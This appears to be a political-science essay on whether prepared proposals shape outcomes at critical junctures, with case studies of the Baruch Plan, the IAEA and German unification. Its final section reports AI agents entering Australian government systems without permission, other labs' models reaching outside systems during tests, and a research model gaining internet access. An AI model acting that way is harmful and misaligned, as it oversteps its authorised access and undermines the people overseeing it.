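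The effects may have differed because indigenous people had different positions in the two countries. Most indigenous Peruvians were poor and rural, with little say in government, while the Malays, who counted as indigenous in Malaysia, held most political offices. An earlier condition can therefore matter a great deal without favouring the same outcome everywhere. To measure its effect, researchers have to compare each country with neighbours where the division was weaker.

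Prepared proposals can belong to any of these categories. If every government receives the same model treaty from an international body, the treaty is a background similarity and cannot explain why only some sign it. If a legislature was about to pass a bill anyway, support for the bill is a rival cause, and the crisis may only have changed when it passed. A draft is a critical antecedent if it exists in only some cases and affects the outcome because somebody takes it up once constraints have loosened.

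In Soifer's scheme, then, a draft becomes part of a productive condition only when a leader adopts it or officials use it to persuade a leader.

Prior conditions can shape international settlements too. In a later essay that Collier and Munck summarize, Ikenberry argues that the order that follows a major war depends on how many of the states involved are democracies and how unequal they are in power. He expects a "constitutional" order, in which agreed rules bind even the strongest state, when many are democracies and one is far more powerful than the rest, as after 1945. Drafters could have written much the same charter for a settlement among dictatorships, but on this argument it would have been less likely to bind anyone.

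### Small differences and the Black Death

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Robinson and the economist Daron Acemoglu make the bolder claim that critical junctures magnify small existing differences in institutions, so countries that were once similar "drift apart". They define a critical juncture as a major event, or several factors together, that disrupts a country's balance of political and economic power. The outcome they study is whether institutions are inclusive, which favours growth, or extractive, which benefits a predatory elite and holds growth back.

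The Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347, is one of Acemoglu and Robinson's main examples. It killed so many people that labour became scarce, and surviving peasants could ask for better terms. Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold down English wages, but landlords competed for workers, and serfdom gradually died out. In much of eastern Europe, landlords instead tied peasants more closely to the land, and by 1600 serfdom there was harsher than before the plague. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the contrast to modest differences before 1347, when eastern towns were somewhat weaker and eastern landlords somewhat better organized. LitCharts' *Critical Juncture*, a study guide to their book, summarizes the general lesson: the direction of change depends on who controls the institutions.

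The differences may not have been small. The historian Robert Brenner had argued in 1976 that the fall in population could not explain the decline of serfdom, since opposite results followed it in east and west. His explanation also relied on the balance of power between lords and peasants, but he thought that peasants in western Germany had built up strong village institutions over centuries, while those east of the Elbe had much less experience of organizing against their lords. If he was right, the plague exposed a difference that was already large.

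The timing is also a problem. Eastern landlords imposed many of the new restrictions in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when they were selling more grain to the west, so the grain trade could be a later cause of the divergence. The plague may also have been less severe in some regions. Izdebski and colleagues (2022) used ancient pollen to trace how much land people farmed. They found that farming declined sharply in some regions after the plague but continued or even grew in others, including parts of eastern Europe. Where few people died, labour did not become scarce as the argument requires.

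Capoccia objects more broadly to explanations that go straight from prior conditions to outcomes, because they leave out the politics in between. Kalyvas's research on confessional parties illustrates the problem. France had the social conditions that accompanied such parties elsewhere, but none emerged there, so a researcher who looked only at those conditions would have made the wrong prediction.

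Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that a crisis can magnify small differences is a reason to think that a draft proposal could matter, but it is not evidence that any particular draft will. The argument appeals to people who draft proposals because a draft is a small difference that takes little work to create, and a few people's work might change a country's institutions for generations. However, any two countries differ in hundreds of small ways before a shock. Most of these differences have no lasting effect, and historians notice the ones that fit what happened later.

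### Whether ideas tell people what they want

The political scientist Mark Blyth argues in *Great Transformations* (2002) that in a deep crisis people may not know where their interests lie until they accept some idea of what has gone wrong. The book studies how new economic institutions emerged from the Depression of the 1930s and the downturn of the 1970s. Blyth therefore questions our earlier assumption that a leader who picks up a draft has fixed aims and is looking for a way to achieve them.

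The argument depends on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A gambler faces risk, because the odds are known. People face uncertainty when a situation is so unusual that they have no basis for working out the odds. In a severe slump, for example, a trade union wants its members to keep their jobs but does not know whether to accept wage cuts. Cuts will save jobs if employers are dismissing workers because wages are too high, but if the reason is that customers have stopped buying, cuts will leave people with even less to spend. The union needs a theory of the slump before it can tell which policy is in its interest.

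For Blyth, powerful groups compete to define what kind of crisis a country is in, because falling prices or output do not settle the question. Each group promotes a diagnosis along with institutions that would solve the problem as they define it. Once they have persuaded enough others, they can build a coalition for the new institutions. In Blyth's account, the state led this effort in the 1930s and business led it in the 1970s. Business campaigned for policies that put low inflation first, and other groups came to see these policies as in their own interest, although their economic position did not make this obvious.

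Ron Krebs makes a similar argument about small wars and executive power. Leaders may present a war as transformational, meant to civilize another country, or as restoring an earlier state of affairs. Transformational wars usually fall short of the hopes leaders raised, and pressure for institutional reform often follows. So two wars of similar length and cost can have different effects at home because leaders described their purpose differently.

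The opposing view is that people with settled interests choose the ideas that suit them. Peter Gourevitch's *Politics in Hard Times* (1986) explains responses to economic crises largely through coalitions of business, labour and farmers, whose preferences depend on their place in the economy. In Sweden in 1933, the Social Democrats won the farmers' party's support for public works by agreeing to protect farm prices. Workers wanted jobs and farmers wanted better prices, and neither group needed a new economic theory to know what it wanted. On this view, ideas about public spending succeeded because they suited a coalition with enough votes.

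Blyth's account of the 1970s is open to this criticism. If business won the argument because it could pay for research and publicity, its power explains why its ideas prevailed. Blyth could answer that power does not explain why business chose these ideas, or why groups with different interests came to believe them.

Dated records can help decide between the two views in a given case. If a union demanded higher public spending before it had heard the new theory, the theory did not create the demand. If the union changed its position after accepting a new diagnosis, while its members' circumstances stayed the same, Blyth's explanation is more convincing. Comparing similar unions in different countries also helps, because unions in the same economic position should make much the same demands if interests come first.

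The answer affects how much a prepared proposal can achieve. If Blyth is right, a persuasive proposal can create some of its own supporters. If interests come first, a draft needs a strong coalition that already wants something like it, and such a coalition could probably pay someone to write another. But neither view requires the idea to exist before the crisis. The slumps of the 1930s and 1970s lasted for years, long enough for people to develop and debate new proposals. Preparation should matter more when people have to decide within weeks.

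### Two leaders and one draft

When a prepared draft matters more, it can also matter more who is in charge. Suppose, as an invented example, that a crisis is coming and two leaders are equally likely to be in office when it arrives. One sympathizes with a certain reform and the other is sceptical. The table gives the probability that each would adopt it.

| | Sympathetic leader | Sceptical leader | Average | Gap between leaders |
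|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a prepared draft | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Without a draft | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| Difference the draft makes | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.35 |

The draft nearly triples the overall chance of adoption, from 0.125 to 0.35, as expected under the middle thesis. It also makes the choice of leader more important, since the gap between the two leaders' chances of adopting the reform grows from 0.15 to 0.5. The sympathetic leader wanted the reform but had no time to design it, so the draft removes the main obstacle. It makes little difference under the sceptical leader, who did not want the reform.

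A prepared draft also makes the outcome harder to predict. Someone who always bet against the reform would win 87.5 per cent of the time without a draft, but only 65 per cent with one. By Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, the crisis with a prepared draft is the clearer critical juncture, because the decision depends more on who makes it.

Other numbers would reverse this result. Suppose the sceptical leader objected only that nobody had worked out the details, and the draft raises this leader's probability of adopting the reform to 0.5 instead of 0.1. The average is then 0.55, but the gap between the leaders is only 0.1, smaller than without a draft. If the other figures stay as they are in the table, the gap shrinks whenever the sceptical leader's probability with a draft is between 0.45 and 0.75. If that probability stays at 0.1, the gap still shrinks if the sympathetic leader is good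 at improvising and has a probability above 0.55 of adopting the reform without a draft. That probability can be at most 0.6 if the draft doesn't make this leader less likely to adopt the reform.

In general, a draft widens the gap between two leaders' chances of adopting a reform if it helps more with the leader who was already more likely to adopt it. This depends on why the leaders would otherwise refuse. A draft can overcome doubts about whether a reform is workable, but it is less likely to change the mind of someone who rejects the reform's aim. Under the strong thesis, both leaders would certainly adopt the reform if they had the draft and certainly not adopt it if they didn't. The gap would be zero in either case, so it would not matter who was in office.

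The example assumes that the draft causes the higher rate of adoption. In real cases, the same political strength may explain both why a draft exists and why a government adopts it, which is the backdoor problem Waldner raised.

Suppose a sympathetic leader adopts a reform with probability 0.4 and a sceptical one with probability 0.1, whether or not a draft exists. Supporters write drafts only in countries where a sympathetic leader has a 0.8 chance of being in office. In the other countries the chance is 0.2. Governments with a draft then adopt the reform 34 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1), and governments without one 16 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1). The drafts seem to roughly double the rate of adoption even though they have no effect.

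A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing countries whose leaders held similar views before the crisis, and by looking for drafts written by people who had no reason to expect a sympathetic government. If a small group wrote a draft while its allies were out of power, and an unexpected crisis later brought those allies into office, the draft is unlikely to be a by-product of their political strength. The researcher would still need evidence that the new leaders used the draft and would not have quickly written something similar themselves.

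## Two tests of preparation in atomic control and German unification

Governments discussed whether an international body should control atomic energy for nearly seventeen months after Hiroshima, and failed to agree. Germany was unified less than eleven months after the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989. Several proposals competed in each case, and the records show who backed each one and when. Researchers can therefore ask which proposals were ready when constraints loosened, and whether their readiness decided the outcome.

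### From Hiroshima to the Acheson–Lilienthal report

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI and other new technologies. It names two conditions under which officials may take radical proposals seriously: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international politics. Both were present in late 1945. Many people expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in any future major war, and a second world war had convinced many that ordinary diplomacy did not work. While the United States was the only country with the bomb, several American generals and writers even argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build one.

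Few people could prepare for this moment, because the bomb was secret until August 1945. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on controlling atomic energy. He did not explain how control would work, and Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, proposed sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. In November 1945 Bush added a sequence of stages that would end with the United States giving up its bombs. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a version of this plan after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets.

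American officials therefore wrote their most detailed plan during the crisis. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, which took advice from a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, chaired the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. They finished the Acheson–Lilienthal report in about two months.

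The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. A uranium mine looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions. The consultants therefore proposed to take all dangerous work away from nations. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the production plants and do all research on explosives. Nations could operate power reactors under licence. Under this plan, any uranium mine run by a nation would be a violation, whatever the uranium was for.

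The consultants also planned for a breakdown. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if governments seized the plants on their own territory, no country would get them all.

Two parts of the plan were weak. The consultants hoped that adding another isotope to reactor fuel would make the fuel very hard to use in bombs. Other scientists soon criticized this idea, and it has not worked. The report was also vague about what would happen to the existing bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe think the vagueness was probably deliberate, because some supporters wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted the UN to have them.

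### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for a report others had written. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to keep working under him, partly because they wanted to be free to disagree in public.

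Historians differ over how much Baruch changed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, he made one major change when he added guaranteed punishment for violators and removed the Security Council veto over it. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that he left most mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step.

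Most of the argument at the time was about the veto, which probably mattered less than the survey. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, with or without a vote in the Council. The order of the steps affected security directly. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

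Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order of steps. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and would settle the details of control separately. Only the United States had any bombs. Each government was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. State Department officials had drafted a more flexible timetable in December 1945, under which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete, but neither Baruch nor Gromyko proposed it.

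On 30 December 1946 the twelve-member Commission approved a report containing Baruch's main proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a cable sent that day, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), complained that Gromyko wanted to return the talks to where they had been in June. He still opposed any change to the veto and wanted the ban first. Many Americans saw the vote as a success. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called it a historic agreement, and Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, took it as a tribute to the fairness of the proposal. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks continued without result until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

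### Whether agreement was possible in 1946

The Baruch Plan was a near miss only if agreement was a real possibility. The American government made giving up its atomic monopoly official policy, but support was shallow. The United States had brought most of its troops home and relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope of agreement it had and was negotiating for propaganda.

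American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Wu reports that estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. Secrecy distorted judgement even inside the government. A war plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven.

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* examines his cables from late 1946, which show that he followed the talks on atomic control closely. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Soviet Union could have used its veto there, so the proposal conceded less than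 it appears to. The cables do not show that Stalin thought an agreement was possible, or even that he wanted one. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. That is only a recollection, but the crash programme supports it.

Several writers conclude that the rivalry made agreement impossible. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls the plan an early victim of the Cold War, and Zaidi and Dafoe think its failure had more than enough causes. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have given them a list of targets in the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have changed the result, and think success would have required very different historical circumstances, such as equal military power.

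One of their alternatives seems less remote than the others. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. This scenario changes only one fact, so it respects the minimal-rewrite rule. But a more accommodating government would still have had to go much further to let foreigners run its uranium mines. Wu also discusses the possibility that American recognition of a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe might have won a concession on inspectors, but nobody can confirm or refute this.

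The evidence suggests that the Baruch Plan did not come close to succeeding. The period may still have been a juncture for American policy, since Truman's government could have offered much less than it did. Baruch's role shows why contingency and importance need to be assessed separately. Truman could easily have picked someone else, who might have presented the consultants' plan unchanged, but Stalin would probably have rejected that plan too.

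### What the International Atomic Energy Agency inherited

Agreement became possible once governments aimed for less. By the end of 1953 Stalin was dead, the fighting in Korea had stopped, and both powers had atomic bombs, which nobody expected a new agency to take away. On 8 December President Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that governments contribute uranium from their stocks to an international agency, which would store it and supply it for peaceful uses. The Soviet government was sceptical at first. According to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, it joined the talks because it hoped for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy.

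Officials from twelve governments met in Washington for seven weeks before adopting the *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), which the National Security Archive has published. That autumn 82 states discussed the statute in New York, and *Atoms for Peace*, a law review article, records that 70 signed it on 26 October. An uprising had just begun in Hungary, and the Suez war started three days later. The statute took effect in July 1957. Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, considered the success of the negotiations their most significant feature.

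Several ideas from 1946 reappear in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Like the Atomic Development Authority, it was to combine inspection with technical help, so that governments would have a reason to welcome its staff. The IAEA's drafters also kept the proposal for international custody of nuclear material, but it was mostly not put into practice. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* lists custody among the roles that the agency never or only partly received. In 2019 the agency took delivery of uranium for a small fuel reserve in Kazakhstan. The drafters left out international ownership of mines and the monopoly on dangerous work.

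The drafters also left out Baruch's proposal to punish violators without allowing a veto. When the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its commitments, it reports the matter to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. This is close to what Gromyko wanted in 1946. The resemblances do not prove that the drafters took these ideas from the earlier plans, because anyone designing such an agency would have faced similar problems. Proof would require notes or early drafts that refer to the 1946 plans.

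The IAEA's two purposes, to promote atomic energy and to prevent its military use, have not changed since 1957. Roehrlich (2022), in *Inspectors for Peace*, calls this mission paradoxical, because spreading nuclear knowledge may help governments that want a bomb. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, countries that joined it without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Governments added this much stronger system of inspection without changing the agency's founding purposes, which is an example of layering.

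The rules for the IAEA's board have been fairly durable too. The founders reserved seats for the members "most advanced" in atomic technology, originally five members plus the leading member in each region those five did not cover. There were nine such seats by the time the statute appeared in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), and there have been ten since 1989. Because the statute sets a criterion instead of naming countries, the board could make room for a newcomer such as China without taking a seat from anyone, which the Security Council cannot do. No government can veto an amendment, but two thirds of the members must accept it. In 1999 members approved an expansion of the board from 35 seats to 43, but a quarter of a century later too few had ratified it.

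The plan for an international monopoly has recently returned in writing about AI, eighty years after its defeat, but it is no easier to adopt. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers it as an option where restrictions on AI development might fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), however, finds that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from Baruch's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, while states controlled early nuclear technology, and that verifying what a country does with AI is likely to be harder.

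### The opening of the Berlin Wall

On the evening of 9 November 1989, Günter Schabowski, a member of East Germany's ruling Politburo, read out new travel rules that he had not studied. They were meant to take effect the next day, and people would still have to apply for permission to leave. A journalist asked when the rules would take effect, and Schabowski said immediately, as far as he knew. Thousands of people went to the crossings, where the guards had no instructions. Shortly before midnight Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at Bornholmer Strasse, let the crowd through. The historian Mary Elise Sarotte explains how this happened in *The Collapse: The Accidental Opening of the Berlin Wall*, which is reviewed in *New Histories of the End of the Cold War and the Late Twentieth Century*.

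Constraints had been loosening for months. Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not protect Eastern European governments from their citizens. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September, and on 9 October the police in Leipzig did not stop about 70,000 demonstrators. The East German leaders were already preparing to ease travel. The accident therefore probably changed when and how the border opened more than whether it opened. But it also deprived the government of the best thing it had to bargain with, since West Germany might have paid a great deal for an orderly opening.

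### Why existing Western institutions won

Sarotte, in *1989*, compares four models for Germany and for Europe's wider order after the Wall opened.

| Model | Main supporters | What it relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-power restoration | Gorbachev | The legal rights that the victors of 1945 still held in Germany | The four ambassadors met in December 1989, but West Germany protested and Washington did not pursue it |
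| Confederation | Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, at first | New joint bodies linking two German states | Kohl abandoned it early in 1990 |
| "Heroic" | Gorbachev and, with a different aim, East German dissidents | A new security system for all of Europe, and a reformed East Germany | Gorbachev never worked out the details, and few East Germans voted for the dissidents |
| "Prefab" | Kohl and President George H. W. Bush | West Germany's constitution and currency, the European Community and NATO | Governments adopted it in 1990 |

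Kohl had no timetable for unification when the Wall opened. On 28 November he announced a ten-point plan for "confederative structures" that might lead to a single state years later. According to Dickinson College's summary of an article by Sarotte, he was responding to early signs that Washington might accept Gorbachev's four-power approach. Kohl did not consult his allies or even his foreign minister. By January about 2,000 people were leaving East Germany every day, and it was no longer clear that the country would survive long enough to join a confederation.

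Extending West Germany's institutions was much faster than designing new ones. The West German constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, provided two routes to unity. Under Article 23, other parts of Germany could join the existing state, as the Saarland had done in 1957. Under Article 146, the Basic Law would lapse once the German people had freely adopted a new constitution. Joining under Article 23 took one vote in the East German parliament, while using Article 146 would have required drafting and approving a constitution.

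East German voters also had a say. In the free election of 18 March 1990, the parties allied with Kohl won 48 per cent of the vote, and the dissidents of Alliance 90 won just under 3 per cent. A round table of dissidents and older parties had been drafting a new constitution for East Germany. The draft was finished in early April, but the new parliament declined to consider it. In August the parliament voted for East Germany to join West Germany, which it did on 3 October.

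The winning model was "prepared" in an unusually strong sense. Friedman meant ideas that people develop and keep available, whereas the Western institutions already had courts, money and armies. East German voters had watched these institutions at work on West German television for years. Pierson's set-up costs help explain why existing institutions had such an advantage, because supporters of a new European security system would have had to create its institutions while the old order was collapsing.

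Written plans for unification seem to have been much less useful. In 1952 the West German government set up a research council to prepare for reunification, including the conversion of the eastern economy. The council closed in 1975, and its reports appear to have played little part in 1990. The plans were written for this event, but nobody had updated them or kept a staff who knew them.

### The choices of Kohl, Bush and Gorbachev

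Kohl could have unified the country more slowly. The Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, recommended converting East German wages at two eastern marks to one western mark. Kohl chose one to one, and the western mark became East Germany's currency on 1 July. This pleased voters and discouraged people from moving west, but many eastern firms could not afford the new wages. Three months before unification became official, the shared currency had already made it very hard to reverse.

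Bush could have sided with Margaret Thatcher, who wanted to slow unification, or with François Mitterrand, who also had doubts. Instead he supported Kohl early and insisted in return that all of Germany belong to NATO. His government was less certain about the terms. On 9 February 1990 his secretary of state, James Baker, suggested to Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" east if a united Germany stayed in it. Bush and his advisers dropped this proposal within weeks because it could have left eastern Germany outside the alliance.

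Gorbachev had legal rights over Germany and more than 300,000 soldiers in the east. He could have made his consent depend on German neutrality, as Stalin had proposed in 1952. On 10 February he told Kohl that the Germans should decide about unity themselves, and he got no written commitment on NATO in exchange. In July he accepted NATO membership. The final settlement limited the size of the German army and kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the east, and Germany paid 12 billion marks and lent another 3 billion without interest. According to the Publishers Weekly review of Sarotte's *1989*, she sees Kohl as the key figure and credits him with outmanoeuvring Gorbachev through aid and sometimes misleading diplomacy.

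Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who worked on German policy in Bush's White House, also stress choice in *To Build a Better World*. Officials have an obvious reason to think their decisions mattered. But according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 12-4 on To Build a Better World*, their book uses documents from several countries, so other historians can check their account.

Some scholars see much less room for choice. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline pushed the Soviet Union into retreat and that Gorbachev's ideas mattered less than many people think. In *1989*, another review of Sarotte's book, Dale (2009) notes that alternatives were on offer but describes the winners as dedicated to preserving the main institutions of the existing order. On this view, Western institutions spread east because the West was stronger, and their readiness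 helped only a little.

Western power explains a good deal. A bankrupt Soviet Union could delay unification but could hardly stop it without force. Western power explains the details less well, because the Western governments wanted different things. If Bush had agreed with Thatcher, an equally strong West would have pushed for a slower and perhaps different settlement. Western power was also compatible with either constitutional route, Article 23 or Article 146. Gorbachev's choices probably affected the terms of unification more than whether it happened.

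The settlement has lasted. The Basic Law, which its drafters regarded as provisional, is still Germany's constitution, and a united Germany is still in NATO and the European Union. NATO and the Union later admitted most of East Germany's former allies, also by extending existing rules. Sarotte argues that this method had a drawback, because it left Russia on the edge of the new European order. Germany repealed Article 23 in 1990, since no other territory was supposed to join, and later reused the number for an article on the European Union.

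### How the prepared-ideas thesis fares

Both cases support the weak thesis that preparation changes which options people have. Without the consultants' work, Baruch would have had little more than general calls for inspection and shared information. Their plan for an Atomic Development Authority was a different option, and the American government took it seriously because it was so detailed. In Germany, Article 23 made it possible to complete unification within months.

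The German case also suggests that preparation can narrow the choice. Once a fast and familiar route to unification was open, the dissidents had to defend a constitution that was still being written. They might have lost anyway, given how badly they did in the election.

The evidence on the middle thesis, that leaders are more likely to adopt a prepared proposal, is mixed. Baruch adopted most of the existing plan, although he resented it. The plan's detail did not persuade the Soviet government, and some of it made the plan less acceptable by showing exactly how far foreigners would reach into Soviet industry. The IAEA began as an idea in a speech, and officials could take almost three years to work out its rules because no crisis forced a decision.

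Germany fits the middle thesis better. The most complete model won, and Gorbachev's vision of a common European home was hurt by its lack of detail. But the most complete model also had the richest and most powerful supporters. When a draft appears where its allies are already strong, the effect of preparation is hard to separate from the effect of power. The case would be a better test of preparation if a weak government had sponsored the ready-made model and a strong one the vague model.

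Neither case supports the strong thesis that the available proposals determine the outcome. In mid-1946 there was an American plan for atomic control and a Soviet one, and a historian could not tell from the texts alone that both would fail. In 1990 the Basic Law contained two routes to German unity, prepared by the same people on the same day. To explain why Germany took one of them, a historian needs to know about the East Germans who were leaving, the March election and Kohl.

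The contrast between the two Soviet leaders is also hard to reconcile with the strong thesis. Each proposal needed Moscow's consent, which Stalin refused and Gorbachev gave. The two men differed in their alternatives to agreement as well as in personality. Stalin expected to have his own bomb within a few years, so he could let the talks fail. Gorbachev needed Western credit and could keep East Germany only by force, which he had ruled out. A government's alternatives may therefore matter more than the quality of the draft, but the leaders' positions were too different for this comparison to show how much their personalities mattered.

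### What two selected cases cannot establish

Both cases are famous, and historians know a lot about them partly because people wrote so many proposals. A crisis in which nobody had a plan would leave fewer documents and attract fewer books. Without such crises for comparison, researchers cannot tell how often leaders improvise successfully, so they cannot estimate how much preparation raises the chance of adoption.

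The two cases also differ in almost everything that might affect the result. The Baruch Plan would have created a new organization between rivals and required the strongest state to give up a weapon. German unification extended organizations that already worked to people who had voted to join. Any of these differences could explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Adding the IAEA to the comparison helps a little, because it dealt with the same technology and the same two powers, but by then both had the bomb and Stalin was dead.

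Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the history of atomic control is a single observation, since one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend learning less from the outcome and more from how decision-makers formed beliefs and reacted to information. On that evidence, the timing of preparation deserves more attention than the thesis usually gives it. In 1944, the people who knew about the bomb were not free to discuss it widely, and most of those who might have worked out a system of control did not know about it. The consultants could not start until January 1946, five months after Stalin's crash programme began.

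## Whether recent AI events have loosened constraints on governments

By January 1946 hardly anyone doubted that the atomic bomb had changed what governments would discuss. It is less clear whether the AI events of 2025 and 2026 have done the same. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have broken into outside computers. Two leading companies have paused work on new models, and the presidents of the United States and China have agreed that their governments should talk about the risks. Judging whether any of this has loosened constraints requires separating each event from its effect on what governments will accept.

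### Signs that do not depend on the result

Turner could study January 1933 through documents that earlier historians had not seen. The equivalent records for 2026 are mostly closed, so for now the evidence is what governments do in public. Four kinds of behaviour would suggest that constraints have loosened, but each resembles another that would be weaker evidence.

| Sign | Earlier example | Too weak to count |
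|---|---|---|
| A government reverses a stated position | In 1990 Gorbachev accepted a united Germany in NATO | A speech about risks that commits the speaker to nothing |
| Rivals open talks | American and Soviet officials worked on the IAEA's statute | The same rivals restart talks that had lapsed |
| A veto player loses influence | East Germany's rulers lost control of the border in 1989 | Someone leaves office and the successor has the same objections |
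| An option once dismissed enters official negotiation | In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of uranium mines | Outside experts publish a plan |

These signs can appear even when agreement is out of reach, as was probably the case in 1946, when the rivals talked and a radical option was under discussion. Judging them also requires a baseline. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. A change in what states could agree to should appear as movement away from that position.

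### The Medicare breach and Australia's response

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into Australian government websites without permission, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, and Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed that their models entered real outside systems during tests.

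Australia's government reacted quickly, ordering a review in September. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the recommendations. The government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had meanwhile apologized to members of parliament and described new internal safeguards.

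This looks like a reversal, because in its National AI Plan of December 2025 the same government had stepped back from mandatory rules for high-risk AI and chosen to rely mainly on existing laws. But the breach may only partly explain the change. The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) notes that the government was already escalating before the breach, and describes the breach as accelerating a push for regulation. If ministers were going to introduce a reporting law anyway, the breach changed its timing and perhaps its severity.

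The commitment is also less firm than some headlines suggested. The recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider" compulsory reporting. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presented compulsory reporting as settled. Another recommendation concerns options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders lack the evidence Capoccia and Kelemen would want about which stronger measures officials discussed and dropped.

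None of this required another country's consent. Albanese stressed the need for global safeguards, according to *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026), but Australia has no frontier AI company and little power to make the United States or China accept any. The breach would be better evidence that international constraints had loosened if governments that had not been breached began adopting the same reporting rules, or if several of them agreed on a common definition of an incident.

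### What the companies' pauses changed

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and its control over how models behave. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

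One familiar argument against an international limit is that no leading company could risk stopping. The pauses weaken this argument only slightly, because a company risks far less by stopping for eleven days or six weeks than by accepting a limit that a rival might secretly break. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

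Two American companies paused briefly and voluntarily, which is weak evidence of what either the American or the Chinese government would accept. Companies can also end a voluntary pause when they choose. Leading AI companies might act as veto players, because a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals will hesitate to restrain them against their will. It would therefore matter a great deal if these companies asked for compulsory pauses that bound everyone.

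### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The best evidence of movement between governments comes from Donald Trump's meetings with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In September officials held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. At the Washington summit a few days later, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to have a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

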